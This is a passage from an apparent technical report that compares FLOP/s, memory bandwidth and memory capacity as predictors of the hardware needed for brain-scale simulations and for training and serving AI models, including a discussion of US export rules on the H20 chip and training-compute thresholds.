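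Wang and Aimone's *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (2024) is a commentary on a later paper about Lu and colleagues' simulation. They suggest that the largest computers are nearly powerful enough to model every synapse in a human brain. They reason that the simulation had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine, which performs 10^18 operations per second. But that FLOP/s figure corresponds to the GPUs' theoretical peak of 126 petaFLOP/s, and the simulation ran far below it.

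Memory capacity supports their conclusion better. The GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, so a network with ten times as many synapses would need about 2,240 terabytes. El Capitan has more than 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The network would fit, but its speed would still depend on communication.

A simulation also needs more than the right number of neurons to behave like a brain. Igarashi estimates in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be possible around 2034 and that a human one will probably take until after 2044. The estimates account for progress in mapping cell types, connections and activity as well as progress in supercomputers.

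### What learning adds

The calculations and most of the large simulations above leave out lasting changes in synapses. Cremonesi and Schürmann excluded learning to keep their analysis manageable. Feng and colleagues kept all synapses fixed because they considered the biological evidence too weak to set rules for how synapses change across a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the simulations in their hardware estimates could not form new memories.

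A program simulating a network with fixed synapses only reads their strengths, but if the network learns, the program also has to write the new strengths back to memory. A common learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. So the program has to change a synapse both when a spike arrives through it and when the receiving neuron fires.

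The first kind of change roughly doubles the synapse traffic. With 10^14 synaptic events per second and 8 bytes per synapse, a program without learning reads 8 × 10^14 bytes per second. If it also writes every entry back, the traffic is

10^14 events/s × (8 + 8) bytes = 1.6 × 10^15 bytes/s

The second kind can cost much more. The list of synapses is sorted by sending neuron, so the synapses leading to any one receiving neuron are scattered throughout it. To change one of them, the program may have to read and write a whole 64-byte block. If the brain's 10^14 synapses each lead to a neuron that fires once a second, this adds

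10^14 changes/s × (64 + 64) bytes ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 bytes/s

Together the two would require about 18 times as much bandwidth as a network with fixed synapses. A program can avoid most of the traffic from the second by keeping a short record of when each neuron fired. It then makes the missed changes when the next spike arrives through the synapse, since it has to read that synapse's entry anyway. This reduces the traffic to a little over twice that of a network with fixed synapses, plus the traffic from reading the records.

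Learning also adds arithmetic, but not enough to make FLOP/s the limit. Carlsmith gives 3 to 5 FLOP per update for a Hebbian rule, so two updates and the original addition take 7 to 11 FLOP per synaptic event. With 16 bytes of traffic, the arithmetic intensity is 0.4 to 0.7 FLOP per byte, which is several times higher than without learning but still hundreds of times too low to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy.

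Memory capacity also becomes a harder constraint, because the program has to store the changed synaptic strengths, though it could still regenerate which neurons are connected. At 4 bytes each, the strengths of 100 trillion synapses alone would fill 400 terabytes, about a third of the fast memory on the LineShine nodes that Feng and colleagues used. If the simulated brain also formed new synapses and lost old ones, the program would have to store those changes too. Golosio and colleagues leave methods for doing this across many GPUs to future work.

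Simulating learning also requires much longer simulations, because synapses change over seconds to months. Wang and Aimone therefore want simulations to run much faster than biology. At Lu and colleagues' best speed, simulating one year would take 65 years, even without the extra work of changing the synapses. An earlier analysis that Cremonesi and Schürmann cite found that small clusters of ordinary processors cannot run even medium-sized learning networks in real time.

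Wang and Aimone speculate that learning and branching neurons may eventually make neurons more demanding to simulate than synapses. The Fugaku simulation supports this for branching neurons. Whether it holds for learning depends on the learning rule. Simple rules such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity mostly add traffic at the synapses, and only a rule that requires extensive calculation within each neuron would shift the work towards arithmetic.

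## Which measure predicts how AI models train and run?

AI models often use much more of a computer's arithmetic capacity than brain simulations, which leave nearly all of it idle. The measure that best predicts a model's speed depends on what it is doing. FLOP/s is a good guide to how fast a chip trains a model or processes a prompt, because each time the chip reads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory, it uses them on many pieces of text. Memory bandwidth is usually a better guide to how fast a model writes its answer. The number of FLOP used in training has also tracked how capable models are, but better algorithms have weakened that link.

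### Training and reading a prompt

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a model uses each of its weights for about one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, whether it is reading or writing. At 16 bits each, the weights fill 140 gigabytes. Reading and writing differ in how many tokens the chip can process each time it fetches those 140 gigabytes from memory.

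The model receives the whole prompt at once, so the chip can process all the tokens together. With 1,000 tokens, each 2-byte weight is used in 2,000 operations, which gives an arithmetic intensity of about 1,000 FLOP per byte. An H100 needs only about 300 FLOP per byte to reach its peak FLOP/s.

Training text also exists in advance. In each step, the program runs a large batch of text through the model, works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights. A batch often contains a million tokens or more. If 1,000 chips divide a million tokens among them, each chip still processes 1,000 tokens each time it reads the weights.

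Training takes a lot of memory because the program reuses its intermediate results when it works out the errors. Gholami and colleagues report that discarding most of these results and recalculating them later can cut the memory required up to fivefold, with only 20 percent more arithmetic. Brain simulations that regenerate their synapses also save memory by doing more arithmetic.

Because arithmetic is the main limit, training time follows fairly directly from FLOP/s. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, a policy paper from an American think tank, estimates how long the Chinese company Tencent would have needed to train its model Hunyuan-Large on 2,700 H20s, chips that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The training reportedly took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 4.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If they achieved 40 percent of it, the time would be

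3.5 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 4.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s) ≈ 2.2 × 10^7 s

or a little over eight months. The same number of H100s would take about 38 days.

The 40 percent is the chips' utilisation, the share of peak FLOP/s that they achieve. The think tank assumed 40 to 90 percent, and the estimated time at 40 percent is more than double the time at 90 percent. V3, a model of about the same size from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, allows a rough check. DeepSeek says it trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips. If V3 took about as many FLOP as Hunyuan-Large, its chips averaged at least a third of their 16-bit peak. The largest brain simulations reached 1 or 2 percent utilisation.

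Utilisation depends partly on interconnect bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that chips with slow links spend too much of their training time waiting for data from each other.

### Writing one token at a time

A model can't process the tokens of its answer together, because each one depends on those before it. To write a single token for a single user, the chip has to read every weight. At the H100's bandwidth, the 70-billion-weight model takes

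140 × 10^9 bytes ÷ 3.35 × 10^12 bytes/s ≈ 42 milliseconds

per token, or 24 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes only 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. (One H100 has too little memory for this model. Two could hold it, and would ideally take 21 milliseconds because each would read half of the weights.)

A server can use each reading of the weights more efficiently by writing answers for many users at once. The table shows how this changes the limit, still using the bandwidth and arithmetic speed of one H100 and counting only the weights.

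| Users in the batch | Reading the weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42 | 0.14 | 24 | 24 |
| 64 | 42 | 9 | 24 | 1,500 |
| 296 | 42 | 42 | 24 | 7,100 |
| 600 | 42 | 85 | 12 | 7,100 |

Up to about 300 users, adding another barely slows the answers. Beyond that, FLOP/s limits the chip's total output, and more users only make everyone's answers slower. The same chip can therefore be limited by either memory bandwidth or FLOP/s, depending on how many people are using it.

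Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 hardly changes this threshold, because it halves the bytes to read and the H100 also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. The blog post *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates a threshold of 295 tokens for 8-bit weights. Lower precision speeds up the model whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed is the limit, without changing which one applies.

The design of the model matters more. Most newer models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the weights. This speeds up serving a single user, because the chip reads only those weights. But in a batch, different tokens need different weights. If each token uses a sixteenth of them, the batch has to be 16 times as large, about 4,700 users, before each weight is used for about 300 tokens.

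Programmers can also use the chip's idle arithmetic capacity. In speculative decoding, a method that needs little computation guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one reading of its weights, as if they were part of a prompt. Wrong guesses waste some arithmetic, but the chip has capacity to spare. Another method is to process part of a new user's prompt during the same reading that produces tokens for other users.

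### Long conversations

Batching doesn't help with everything a model reads. To write the next token, the model looks back at the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. It stores some numbers about each earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again. Llama 3, a model from Meta, stores two sets of 1,024 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers in the 70-billion-weight version. At 16 bits, that is

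2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 330,000 bytes per token

The stored data for a 10,000-token conversation take up 3.3 gigabytes. All users share the same weights, but the chip has to read each user's conversation data separately at every step. With 43 such users, these data are as large as the weights, so each step takes twice as long.

The model performs only about 8 FLOP for each byte of stored attention data, and adding users doesn't raise that number. In the example, each additional user adds about 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic per step, plus the time to read that user's conversation. The reading takes longer than the arithmetic once the conversation exceeds about 1,500 tokens, and beyond that length no batch is large enough to make FLOP/s the limit. At 10,000 tokens, each user adds nearly 1 millisecond of reading and less than 0.2 milliseconds of arithmetic.

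Memory capacity also limits the batch. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, which leaves 500 for conversations after storing the weights. If each conversation is 100,000 tokens long, only 15 fit. Generating the next token in all 15 requires about 24 milliseconds of reading from memory, but the arithmetic would take less than 1 millisecond, so the chips use about 3 percent of their peak FLOP/s. Some newer models store much less per token, so they can handle longer conversations before reaching this point.

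### How accurate are these predictions?

*How fast can an LLM go?* compares this kind of calculation with measured speeds. In one example, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 runs on two H100s with 8-bit numbers and serves 64 users, each with a 1,024-token prompt and an answer of the same length. Reading one prompt should take 37 milliseconds, and writing all 64 answers should take 13 seconds. Even reading all the prompts one after another would take only 2.3 seconds, less than a fifth of the writing time.

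In benchmarks of various chips and settings, most systems reached 20 to 50 percent of the calculated speed. The calculation leaves out the time chips spend exchanging data and the delay in starting each piece of work, and it assumes that chips reach the peak figures on their data sheets. This error of two to five times is modest compared with the error for the cortical microcircuit, where neither FLOP/s nor bandwidth came close to explaining the running time.

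Latency matters more when a system writes very quickly for one user. *InferenceX Articles*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that GPU memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of roughly two to three per generation, while memory latency has not improved. It gives TileRT as an example of a software remedy. TileRT combines all the work for a token into one continuously running program, so that calculation, memory access and communication overlap as much as possible. With TileRT, a model with 744 billion weights on one server of NVIDIA B200 chips reached up to 500 tokens per second for each user, about three times as fast as a whole rack of newer GB300 chips running ordinary software. At that speed, the entire model has 2 milliseconds per token, so delays of a few microseconds in each of its many layers add up.

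### Are compute and bandwidth still growing apart?

Gholami and colleagues estimated that, over 20 years, the peak FLOP/s of server hardware grew 3.0-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. At those rates, the number of operations a chip must perform per byte to stay busy nearly doubles every two years. Memory capacity fell behind model size even faster. Between 2018 and 2022, the largest language models grew 410-fold every two years, while the memory of a single GPU only doubled.

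More recent figures suggest that the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth is no longer widening so quickly. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) report that the 16-bit FLOP/s of AI chips grew 1.38-fold a year, or 1.9-fold every two years. If a GPU generation lasts about two years, SemiAnalysis' figure for bandwidth growth is at least as high. However, the two figures cover different sets of chips. The chips in the leading AI supercomputers improved faster than average, by 1.6-fold a year, or 2.6-fold every two years, which is within SemiAnalysis' range.

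Individual chips show a similar change. The V100 has a 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOP/s, or about 140 FLOP/s for each byte per second of memory bandwidth. The H100 has about 300, but the H200 has only 206 because NVIDIA raised its bandwidth without changing its peak FLOP/s. AMD's MI325X has 217, based on the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*.

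Part of the historical gap may also be less serious than it looks. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers with a more than tenfold increase in computing capability. The switch also halves the bytes per number, so the same bandwidth delivers twice as many numbers. A comparison of FLOP/s with bytes per second includes the increase in computing capability but misses this doubling.

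### Does training FLOP predict what a model can do?

Besides speed, the number of FLOP used in training helps predict how well a model performs. In scaling studies, researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and the error in predicting text falls smoothly as the number of FLOP rises. Researchers can also use FLOP to compare models trained years apart on different hardware, because the measure doesn't depend on information about the chips.

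Abilities outside the laboratory have also risen with compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR that expresses the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a person. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under their model, in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, the growth of the time horizon must be proportional to that of compute.

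This trend alone can't show that FLOP in particular matters, because any two quantities that each grow at a constant rate will track each other. The total memory bandwidth, cost and power use of the same computers also grew. Scaling studies are better evidence because the researchers vary the amount of compute themselves.

FLOP/s is also the standard measure of the size of AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 of them and ranked them by the sum of their chips' advertised peak FLOP/s, without sparsity. By this measure, the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, about equally through more chips and better ones. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and a peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Memory bandwidth affected the ranking only indirectly, because Pilz and colleagues used high-bandwidth memory as one of the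 features to decide whether an unfamiliar chip counts as an AI chip.

Such a tally measures how much arithmetic a machine could do, but not how much of it goes into a model. The same number of FLOP also produces better models as algorithms improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests of AI on one scale, estimates about sixfold a year. The institute's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16- to 60-fold a year, including improvements made after the first stage of training.

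How long a FLOP figure stays meaningful depends heavily on which of these rates is right. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after about two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, after 15 months if it falls sixfold, and after 7 months if it falls sixtyfold. The highest rate is doubtful. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that this rate depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If so, later models could match them with far less compute, even without unusually fast progress at the frontier.

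In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the compute used to train Claude models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient indicator of a model's abilities.

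AI models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and then reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and learn from their successes and failures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the prediction error from pretraining, known as the loss, an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of that stage. But the loss can't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3.

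Training by reinforcement learning also includes using the model, which has to write out attempts at each task before it can learn from them. The speed of this writing usually depends on memory bandwidth, so two training runs with the same number of FLOP can take very different amounts of time on the same chips if one involves much more writing.

These changes affect regulators who use training FLOP to decide which models to cover. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, says the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

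This is not a reason to use memory bandwidth instead. An algorithm that needs fewer operations usually moves less data too, so a threshold in bytes would go out of date in the same way.

### The H20 and the export rules

US restrictions on selling AI chips to China show how chipmakers can get around a rule that uses the wrong measure. The first version, in 2022, was based on both a chip's processing performance and its interconnect bandwidth. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), NVIDIA and others responded by making chips for China with the same peak performance but lower interconnect bandwidth, which put them just outside the rule. The H800 that DeepSeek used was one of these chips.

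In 2023, the government dropped the interconnect limit, switched to "total processing performance" (TPP), and added a limit on performance relative to chip size. TPP is a chip's peak teraFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that works twice as fast with numbers half as long gets the same score at either length, so TPP avoids much of the ambiguity about precision. It doesn't account for memory bandwidth.

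NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory and higher memory bandwidth. The table compares it with three other chips. The times are theoretical minimums for the 70-billion-weight model with 16-bit weights, serving one user, and don't account for whether the model fits in the chip's memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Reading a 1,000-token prompt (ms) | Writing one token (ms) |
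| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 946 | 35 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 141 | 42 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 141 | 29 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6.0 | 108 | 23 |

The H20 is far behind the H100 in TPP but slightly ahead in generating text. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that it was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models, and the Institute for Progress later repeated the figure in its case for a ban. The figure almost exactly matches the difference in memory bandwidth between the two chips. SemiAnalysis published it before mass production began, so it was probably calculated from specifications rather than measured. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives a similar advantage, with 20 percent more tokens per second at peak and, for small batches, 25 percent less delay between tokens.

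With short conversations, the H20's lead over the H100 depends on batch size. The H20 reaches its FLOP/s limit at about 37 users, and above about 44 the H100 writes faster. With conversations longer than about 15,000 tokens, bandwidth limits both chips at every batch size, and the H20 keeps its lead. The H20 was therefore best suited to the fastest-growing kind of work. The Institute for Progress pointed out that reasoning models write long chains of text before they answer, and that developers also use inference (running a finished model) for reinforcement learning and to produce training data.

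In April 2025, the think tank called on the government to stop a Chinese order for about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion. It proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export limits, or restricting any data-centre chip that includes high-bandwidth memory already export-controlled as a separate part. But for immediate action it relied on an existing rule against supplying supercomputers in China, which defines a supercomputer by its FLOP/s. The limit is 200 petaFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic within a certain physical volume. About 2,700 H20s reach it, compared with about 400 H100s. A buyer could therefore get eight times as much memory bandwidth from H20s as from H100s while staying below the limit.

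That month the government told NVIDIA it needed a licence to export H20s to China. NVIDIA (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, about as much as it earned from H20 sales in the same quarter. The government later lifted the ban, and Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes shipments as free to resume.

A numerical limit on memory bandwidth followed in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports to China and Macau case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips that reach either limit still face a presumption of denial. The rule loosened restrictions, because officials had previously presumed denial for some chips below both limits,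 such as the H200. An independent laboratory must also confirm each chip's specifications, including its interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, though the rule sets no limits on those two.

The thresholds are just above the specifications of existing products. The MI325X reaches 99 percent of the TPP limit and 92 percent of the bandwidth limit, and the rule lists it and the H200 as examples of qualifying chips. A manufacturer can no longer make up for reduced arithmetic performance with unlimited bandwidth, as it could under the 2023 rules, but the H20 is well below both limits.

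## What does a measure that combines compute and bandwidth show about brains and computers?

A single H100 can perform about ten operations for every synaptic event in a human brain, but storing the synapses would take about 10,000 H100s. A measure that combines arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity shows this kind of gap, whose size depends on how the computer runs the network. For one copy of a spiking network, an estimate based on FLOP/s alone understates the number of chips needed by a factor of about 100,000. If 1,000 copies share one set of weights, that factor can fall to about six.

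### The combined formula

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy warns that a computer able to match the brain would also have to meet constraints on memory and memory bandwidth. The roofline model covers one of these, and a longer version of it covers the rest. The time for a task is at least the largest of

FLOP needed ÷ FLOP/s

bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

bytes exchanged between chips ÷ interconnect bandwidth

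and the data must also fit in memory.

The formula uses the largest of the three times rather than their sum because chips can usually calculate and move data at the same time (*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*). If nothing overlaps, the total is the sum of the three times, which is at most triple the largest.

The formula gives the minimum number of chips needed to run a simulation in real time. Dividing the FLOP, bytes moved and bytes exchanged per simulated second by what one chip can handle per second gives three minimums. Dividing the stored bytes by one chip's memory gives a fourth. The computer needs at least the largest of these four numbers. The real number will be higher, because the calculation assumes that the work divides evenly and that every chip runs at its peak. According to the textbook, H100s usually reach only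 80 to 85 percent of their peak.

The table compares the H100 with Rubin, the GPU that NVIDIA has in full production in 2026.

| | H100 | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic (FLOP/s) | 9.9 × 10^14 | 4.0 × 10^15 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | 3.35 | 19.2 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 288 |
| Links to other GPUs (gigabytes/s) | 900 | 3,000 |
| FLOP per byte needed to reach peak | 300 | 210 |
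| Full readings of memory per second | 42 | 67 |

Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gave Rubin's bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, but NVIDIA's page lists 19.2. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin needs fewer operations per byte than the H100 to use all of its compute. In 8-bit arithmetic it needs more, about 910 compared with 590, so whether compute is still growing faster than bandwidth depends on the precision.

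### Three versions of a brain-sized network

All three versions below have 10^14 synapses.

- The event-driven version fetches a synapse only when a spike arrives. Each synapse receives one spike per second and takes up 8 bytes, and each event takes one FLOP.
- The dense version stores the network as matrices with 10^15 entries, mostly zeros, as in Cannell's reply to Byrnes. It processes every entry 100 times a second. Each entry takes up one byte and requires a multiplication and an addition.
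- In the shared version, 1,000 copies use one set of 10^14 weights, at one byte each. Each copy uses every weight once a second, again for two operations, and the computer processes all the copies together.

The table shows how many H100s each version would need. The measured-speed column assumes that an H100 would match the RTX 4090's result on the cortical microcircuit, 3.5 billion synaptic events per second. This column applies only to the event-driven version.

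| Version | By FLOP/s | By memory bandwidth | By memory capacity | By measured synaptic events | Largest minimum ÷ FLOP/s figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event-driven, 1 copy | 0.1 | 240 | 10,000 | 29,000 | 100,000 (290,000 by measured speed) |
| Dense, 1 copy | 200 | 30,000 | 12,500 | – | 150 |
| Shared, 1,000 copies | 200 | 30 | 1,250 | – | 6 |

Memory capacity is the tightest hardware limit for the event-driven version, although the measured speed suggests that even 10,000 chips would be too slow. Memory bandwidth limits the dense version, because the chips would have to read the whole network 100 times a second and an H100 can read its whole memory only 42 times a second. Memory capacity limits the shared version. FLOP/s isn't the limit in any row.

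Rubin reduces the number of chips but hardly changes the gaps:

| Version | Rubins by FLOP/s | By memory bandwidth | By memory capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event-driven, 1 copy | 0.03 | 42 | 2,800 |
| Dense, 1 copy | 50 | 5,200 | 3,500 |
| Shared, 1,000 copies | 50 | 5 | 350 |

The event-driven row counts only the synapses. With the Izhikevich model, updating the neurons would take another 10^15 FLOP/s, or about one H100. If the program also read 33 bytes for each neuron every millisecond, it would need the bandwidth of about 1,000 more H100s. Capacity would still be the tightest hardware limit, but FLOP/s would be off by a factor of about 10,000 instead of 100,000.

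The interconnect requirement depends heavily on where the program puts the neurons. If each neuron's 1,000 synapses are scattered at random over 10,000 chips, the computer has to send every spike to nearly 1,000 chips. With 5 bytes per message to identify the neuron, the chips send 5 × 10^14 bytes per second and receive the same number. NVIDIA's link speeds count both directions, so the total to compare with them is 10^15 bytes per second, which the links of 1,100 H100s could carry. But if the messages achieved only 4.4 percent of the links' bandwidth, as Feng and colleagues estimated for small messages on LineShine, the traffic would require about 25,000 H100s.

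Placing neighbouring neurons on the same chip avoids most of this. Each of the 10,000 chips would hold ten million neurons, about as many as Christiano counts as being within a short distance of each other. He estimates traffic over longer distances at only 10^9 bytes per second, a tiny fraction of what one H100's links can carry.

### What sharing weights can and cannot save

The shared version follows a case that Cannell describes. He reasons that one GPU has enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory it needs. The 1,000 GPUs used to store the network can therefore run about 1,000 copies of it. In the table, each copy takes 1.25 H100s. At up to 700 watts per H100, each copy would use about 900 watts, compared with 7 megawatts for the single event-driven copy.

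However, each copy needs its own record of its neurons' voltages or activity levels, just as each user of a language model has a separate conversation. At one byte per neuron, this record takes 100 gigabytes per copy, more than an H100 holds, and raises the requirement to 2.5 H100s per copy. At 33 bytes per neuron, the requirement would be more than 40 H100s per copy. Adding copies reduces each copy's share of the hardware needed for the weights, but not the hardware needed for this record.

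The copies also have to use the same weights at the same time. Copies of a spiking network rarely do, because different synapses are active in each one. The shared network therefore has to be a denser kind, and using each weight only once a second may be too slow for it, since people can recognise an image in a fraction of a second. If every copy used all its weights 100 times a second, each copy would need 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 20 H100s. FLOP/s would then be the limit, and the older method of counting operations would give the right number of chips, as long as each neuron's state took up only a few bytes.

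Sharing would also work for the dense version, which has 10^15 entries. A single copy needs 30,000 H100s, but 1,000 copies would need only about 200 each. With one-byte weights and 16-bit arithmetic, the limit shifts from memory bandwidth to FLOP/s at about 150 copies. How To Scale Your Model works through the same combination for one of Google's AI chips and gets a threshold of 120, half that for two-byte weights.

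That closes the gap between bandwidth and FLOP/s, but the dense version needs 2,000 times as much arithmetic as the event-driven one.

Adding copies doesn't ease the interconnect limit either. When two chips split a large matrix multiplication, each may have to send its partial sums to the other, and each added copy produces more of them. In the textbook's example, arithmetic takes longer than communication only if the matrix dimension split between the chips is larger than about 8,800, regardless of batch size.

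### Which conclusions survive other assumptions?

The firing rate and the number of bytes per synapse are both uncertain, so the table shows the event-driven version on H100s with different values of each, using the low and high firing rates from AI Impacts.

| Bytes per synapse | Spikes per synapse per second | By FLOP/s | By memory bandwidth | By memory capacity | By measured synaptic events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
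| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3 | 1,250 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 60 | 1,250 | 57,000 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 24 | 10,000 | 2,900 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 480 | 10,000 | 57,000 |

Memory capacity remains a tighter limit than bandwidth in every row, and would be up to 42 spikes per synapse per second. Changing the number of bytes per synapse would not move this threshold, because it scales both requirements by the same factor. If the program had to read and write a whole 64-byte block for each 8-byte entry, the threshold would fall to 2.6 spikes per second, still above the high estimate.

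The conclusion about FLOP/s is almost as robust. The smallest gap in the table is between the 0.2 chips needed for arithmetic and the 1,250 needed to store the synapses, a factor of about 6,000. At 100 FLOP per synaptic event, Carlsmith's high figure, the factor falls to about 60. If the neurons are also simulated with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the arithmetic would take about 120 H100s, a tenth of the number needed to store the synapses. FLOP/s becomes the limit only for much more detailed models. The branching neurons simulated on Fugaku would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain, the peak of two million H100s.

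It is less clear whether memory capacity or the measured speed sets the higher minimum number of chips. At 8 bytes per synapse, the measured speed requires more chips if synapses receive more than about 0.35 spikes per second, which is well within the plausible range. If regenerating the synapses and compressing the index saved as much memory as in the LineShine test, the number of H100s needed for memory would fall from 10,000 to 2,200, and speed would be more likely to set the minimum.

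### How much later is parity?

A forecast of when computers will match the brain will be too early if it uses FLOP/s but another resource is the limit. How early it is depends on how far that resource falls short and how fast it grows.

If arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity per chip all double every two years, roughly in line with past growth, the delay is

2 × log2(gap) years

which for the event-driven version is 2 × log2(100,000), or about 33 years. Buying more chips as well as better ones shortens it. The last column assumes that the memory and bandwidth of the leading AI supercomputers grow as fast as their FLOP/s has, 2.5-fold a year.

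| Version | Gap | Delay for a fixed number of chips (years) | Delay for the leading AI supercomputers (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event-driven, 1 copy | 100,000 | 33 | 13 |
| Dense, 1 copy | 150 | 14 | 5 |
| Shared, 1,000 copies | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Each delay is added to the date that a FLOP/s forecast gives for the same version of the network. For the largest machines, the resulting date may already have passed. The Colossus supercomputer had 200,000 chips in March 2025, which at 80 gigabytes per chip is enough memory for 20 copies of the event-driven network. A single chip would need 10,000 times the memory of an H100 to hold one copy. If memory per chip doubled every two years, that would take until about 2050.

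Under NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre, 40,000 Rubin GPUs would provide a combined 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough arithmetic for the synaptic events of 1.6 million brains. But their memory could hold only 14 event-driven networks.

Shared weights also change what a parity date means. In Cannell's case, running even one copy of a brain-sized AI takes more than 1,000 chips, but the same chips can run about 1,000 copies. The first copy is therefore very expensive, while the next several hundred add comparatively little to the cost. A forecaster who looks only at FLOP/s might instead expect the first brain-sized AI to run on one chip and each later one to need its own.

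### Does the result say anything about brains?

The combined measure depends on the algorithm even more strongly than a FLOP/s estimate does. The three versions differ 2,000-fold in the operations they need per copy, but about 24,000-fold in the number of H100s they need. Each result therefore describes a particular program on a particular machine, and no single result is the brain's requirement.

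A related objection is that an AI need not copy the brain's wiring. The 10-gigabyte program that Byrnes had in mind would run on a single H100, which cuts the estimate by thousands of chips. But at two operations per byte, the gap between bandwidth and FLOP/s is still 150-fold, the same as for the dense version, because it depends on operations per byte and not on the size of the network. The gap disappears when many users or copies share the weights, as they do when companies serve language models.

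The ratios also depend on the hardware. According to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, the on-chip memory of Google's AI chips has about 22 times the bandwidth of their external memory. A program that keeps its data in on-chip memory needs only 10 to 20 FLOP per byte to reach the chip's peak FLOP/s. The event-driven network performs an eighth of a FLOP per byte, so most of the arithmetic capacity would still go unused.

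The IPUs that Schöfmann and colleagues used go further in this direction. Putting the memory next to the arithmetic nearly removes the bandwidth limit but makes the capacity limit far worse. Each IPU has about 65 terabytes per second of on-chip bandwidth, so 11 could in theory supply the synapse traffic of a whole brain, at 7 bytes per synapse. But each has only about 0.9 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so storing the synapses would take 780,000 IPUs.

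### Checking the formula against measured speeds

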